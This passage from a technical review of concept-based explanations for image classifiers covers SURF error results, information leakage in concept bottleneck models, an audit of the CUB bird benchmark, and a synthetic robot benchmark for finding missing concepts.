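| MCD (a subspace per concept) | 99.4% | 2.60 | 0.426 |
| HU-MCD (MCD with better image segments) | 99.7% | 1.97 | 0.384 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 1.04 | 0.195 |

The fully random explanation had an error of 3.17 in the class scores, and four of the seven methods did no better. The sparse autoencoder did best on this measure, but on a second task, estimating age from a face, its reconstruction still differed from the network's estimate by 3.67 years on average.

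Part of this error arises because most of these methods weren't designed for what SURF tests. The methods look for a class's concepts only in images of that class, while SURF also applies those concepts to images of other classes. Someone who asks why the network classified an image as a zebra may not care whether the explanation gets the "toaster" score right. But they probably do care about the "horse" score, and an explanation of the zebra score alone can't show why the network scored "zebra" higher than "horse".

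As the number of concepts per class grew, only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily, and then they levelled off. CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE barely improved or got worse on at least one of the two errors. A large SURF error can therefore come from how a method finds and weights its concepts, not only from having too few of them.

SURF applies only to the last layer, where the network itself computes a weighted sum, so any error comes from the explanation. The mapping from an earlier layer to the output is nonlinear, so a weighted sum of concepts would miss some of it even if the concepts were exactly right. An explanation with low error can also be hard to understand. For example, the perfect explanation in the check has one concept for "zebra", defined as whatever the network classifies as a zebra. Kumar and Ahuja recommend reporting SURF together with a separate test of whether people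 understand the concepts.

### When the list is part of the model

A concept bottleneck model predicts the class only from its listed concepts, but information missing from the list often still affects the prediction. Researchers call this *leakage*. Without it, an incomplete list should make the model less accurate.

Suppose two species of bird both have red wings, and a model gives "red wing" a score of 0.91 for one and 0.84 for the other. A user reads both as "yes". The part of the model that predicts the species can use the difference. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines *task leakage* by the condition

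*I*(*ĉ*; *y*) > *I*(*c*; *y*)

where *I* is mutual information, *c* is the concept's true label, *ĉ* is the model's representation of it and *y* is the class. The representation then reveals more about the class than the concept itself does. *Inter-concept leakage* is the same condition with another concept in place of the class.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) uses artificial data in which the concept labels carry no information about the class. A model that passed continuous concept scores to its classifier still classified accurately. When the scores were reduced to yes-or-no answers, accuracy fell to about 50%, as expected with uninformative labels.

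Leakage can be so strong that the concepts' names make no difference. Many recent models use a linear map *W*₁ from activations **z** to concept scores and a second one, *W*₂, from scores to classes. The result is

*W*₂*W*₁**z** = *W***z**

which is an ordinary linear classifier. With enough different concepts, some *W*₂ can produce nearly any *W* one likes. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, built such models for a hundred ImageNet classes with terms from Roman law as concepts, and others with random strings of letters. Both exceeded 85% accuracy. Adding a nonlinear step before the concept scores cut accuracy with the random strings by roughly 25 points, which still leaves it far above the 1% expected from guessing. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) restricts leakage by arranging the concepts in a tree, and with random concepts its model still reached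 75% on the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

An analyst can test for leakage by replacing the model's concept scores with the true labels. If the model relies only on the concepts, this should improve accuracy, because it removes errors in the scores. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that it did so for three kinds of model but sharply reduced the accuracy of a fourth, the label-free bottleneck, which gets its concepts from a language model and scores them without human labels. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes looking at the concepts least related to the class. If the model's scores for those concepts predict the class much better than their true labels do, the scores must contain information beyond the concepts themselves.

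### Auditing the bird benchmark

Most research on bottleneck models uses CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Koh and colleagues reduced its attributes to 112 concepts and gave every bird of a species the same labels. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compares these labels with the original ones, for which one annotator per photograph recorded what was visible. The two sets agree on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. A model that detected exactly what the annotators saw would therefore score about 82% on the usual test of concept accuracy. Current models score about 95%, so they must be inferring many concepts from the species.

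The audit next measured how well the birds could be identified from the concepts alone. The best classifier given only the annotators' labels named the right species 37.5% of the time, while bottleneck models commonly exceed 70%. The concepts could support accuracy above 37.5%, because the annotators made mistakes and a model can detect how red a wing is where the label says only "red". But the gap is large enough to raise the question of where the rest of the accuracy comes from.

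A model may use information that bypasses its concept scores. In a *concept embedding model*, each concept is represented by a vector. The user sees one score per concept, but the model predicts the species from the vectors. Saralajew and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the species from the visible scores and defined the *bypass gap* as the model's accuracy minus the probe's.

| Model | Concept labels | Model's accuracy | Probe on concept scores | Bypass gap (points) |
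|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | Same for whole species | 72.6% | 69.0% | 3.6 |
| Embedding | Same for whole species | 76.9% | 69.7% | 7.2 |
| Bottleneck | Per photograph | 58.2% | 57.2% | 1.0 |
| Embedding | Per photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% | 15.3 |

A weak probe could also produce a gap, but in the last row the same kind of probe reached 68.6% when it had access to the vectors, so the missing information was evidently in the vectors. The standard bottleneck's small gap is harder to interpret, and Saralajew and colleagues note that part of it may come from differences in how the model and the probe were trained.

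A small bypass gap doesn't show that a model relies only on the concepts, because the concept scores themselves can encode the species. To find out how much they do, the researchers trained concept predictors that processed only a small patch of the photograph at a time. A probe on the concept scores identified the species 72% of the time with an ordinary ResNet-50, 43% with patches of 33 by 33 pixels, and 16% with patches of 9 by 9. Most of the species information in the ResNet-50's scores therefore seems to come from a wider view of the bird. Reducing the patch size also changes the network and makes it worse at predicting the concepts, so the drop in accuracy doesn't exactly measure how much the wider view contributes.

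Even with small patches, the model could use shortcuts. When all birds of a species had the same labels, it tended to predict body, wing and tail concepts from the head, which is the best clue to the species. The strongest response was near the correct part for 80% of head concepts and 18% of body concepts. When each photograph had its own labels, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

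The embedding model failed a different test. Blurring the part of the bird that a concept refers to lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was 0.017 more than blurring a random part did. Yet the blur changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so a user watching the concept scores would have seen little sign of its effect.

Species accuracy doesn't show whether a model recognised a curved beak, inferred "curved beak" from the head's colour, or used a vector that the user never sees. Concept accuracy doesn't show this either when all birds of a species share the same concept labels, because a model can then derive all 112 labels from the species. The formal definition of leakage also detects little here, because the true labels together already identify the species and the full set of scores can't reveal more about it.

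### Whether leakage is always a fault

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a model with an incomplete list of concepts needs some leakage, because without it the model will be wrong about whatever the list omits. He trained models on CUB with only 22 of the concepts. A strict bottleneck reached 47.6% accuracy, while a model with 500 extra unlabelled activations reached 73.3%. The second model predicted the concepts about as well and still improved when a user corrected them. To achieve this, he penalised the model's mistakes during training when all 22 concepts had their true values.

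He also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two training runs of the strict model did. This is decent evidence that the leaky model uses the listed concepts in a similar way. It is weaker evidence about the 500 unlabelled activations, which account for roughly 26 points of accuracy that nobody can explain in words. Together, these activations could matter a great deal even if each has a small weight.

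When a user corrects a concept, the unlabelled part of the model usually stays as it was, even if it contains the same mistake. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and Laguna, 2026) presents a model that learns how the concepts and the unlabelled part vary together. A correction to one then also shifts the other, but the model does not label the unlabelled part.

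### Robots with a missing foot

With real photographs, nobody knows for certain which concepts a list lacks. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses drawings of two types of robot, Glorps and Drents. The researchers set the rule that determines a robot's type from body features such as head and foot shape. Feet are either flat or pointy, and each shape comes in five varieties.

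The training pictures contained only six of the ten varieties of foot. An annotator working from these pictures might list the six as separate concepts, without a general concept for flat or pointy feet. In the test pictures, 40% of the robots had one of the other four. All six foot concepts are absent for these robots, so the labels don't show whether their feet are flat or pointy.

An ordinary neural network without concepts was right 88% of the time. A bottleneck model with the right concepts reached 92% after a user had corrected all its concept errors. With the six varieties as its concepts instead, it reached about 86%. It was right on 92% of robots with familiar feet and 77% of those with unfamiliar feet, and corrections could not raise the 77% because there was no concept to correct.

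Three other designs let information from the image bypass the concepts, so they could in principle have made up for the missing one. None did better than the ordinary network after corrections. The embedding model's vectors did contain the shape of the unfamiliar feet, since a probe trained on robots with such feet detected it 99% of the time. A probe trained on familiar feet identified the shape of unfamiliar ones correctly only 30–90% of the time, depending on the case. The model was also trained on familiar feet, so it presumably failed to use the information reliably for the same reason.

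The researchers also tried concepts that software had chosen or labelled. For a bottleneck model with the six varieties of foot and labels from CLIP, correcting every concept lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. They then rounded the model's own concept scores to yes or no. This changed none of its answers about the concepts, but accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the model had been using the decimals. The rounding test is easy to run on real models because it needs no concept labels.

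### What a shortfall reveals

In the robot benchmark, the researchers could split the results by foot type because they had removed the concept themselves. An analyst who didn't know which concept was missing would see only the total accuracies, 86% for the corrected bottleneck and 88% for the ordinary network. These differ by only two points, even though the bottleneck is wrong almost a quarter of the time on one group of robots.

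A larger shortfall would be more concerning, but it wouldn't identify the cause. Leaving out feet, leaving out knees or weighting the head badly could each lower the total by the same amount. The unexplained share in *ICON decomposition* has the same limitation. A low completeness score may also come from a badly trained predictor, and a large SURF error may come from incorrect importance scores.

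The individual errors are more useful than the total for finding a missing concept. Based on the figures above, about two thirds of the mistakes that remain after all the corrections involve unfamiliar feet, although only 40% of the robots have them. An analyst who looked through those pictures would have a fair chance of noticing the feet. Looking wouldn't reveal a missing concept such as JPEG compression, so the analyst would have to compare the pictures' file records or search the activations instead.
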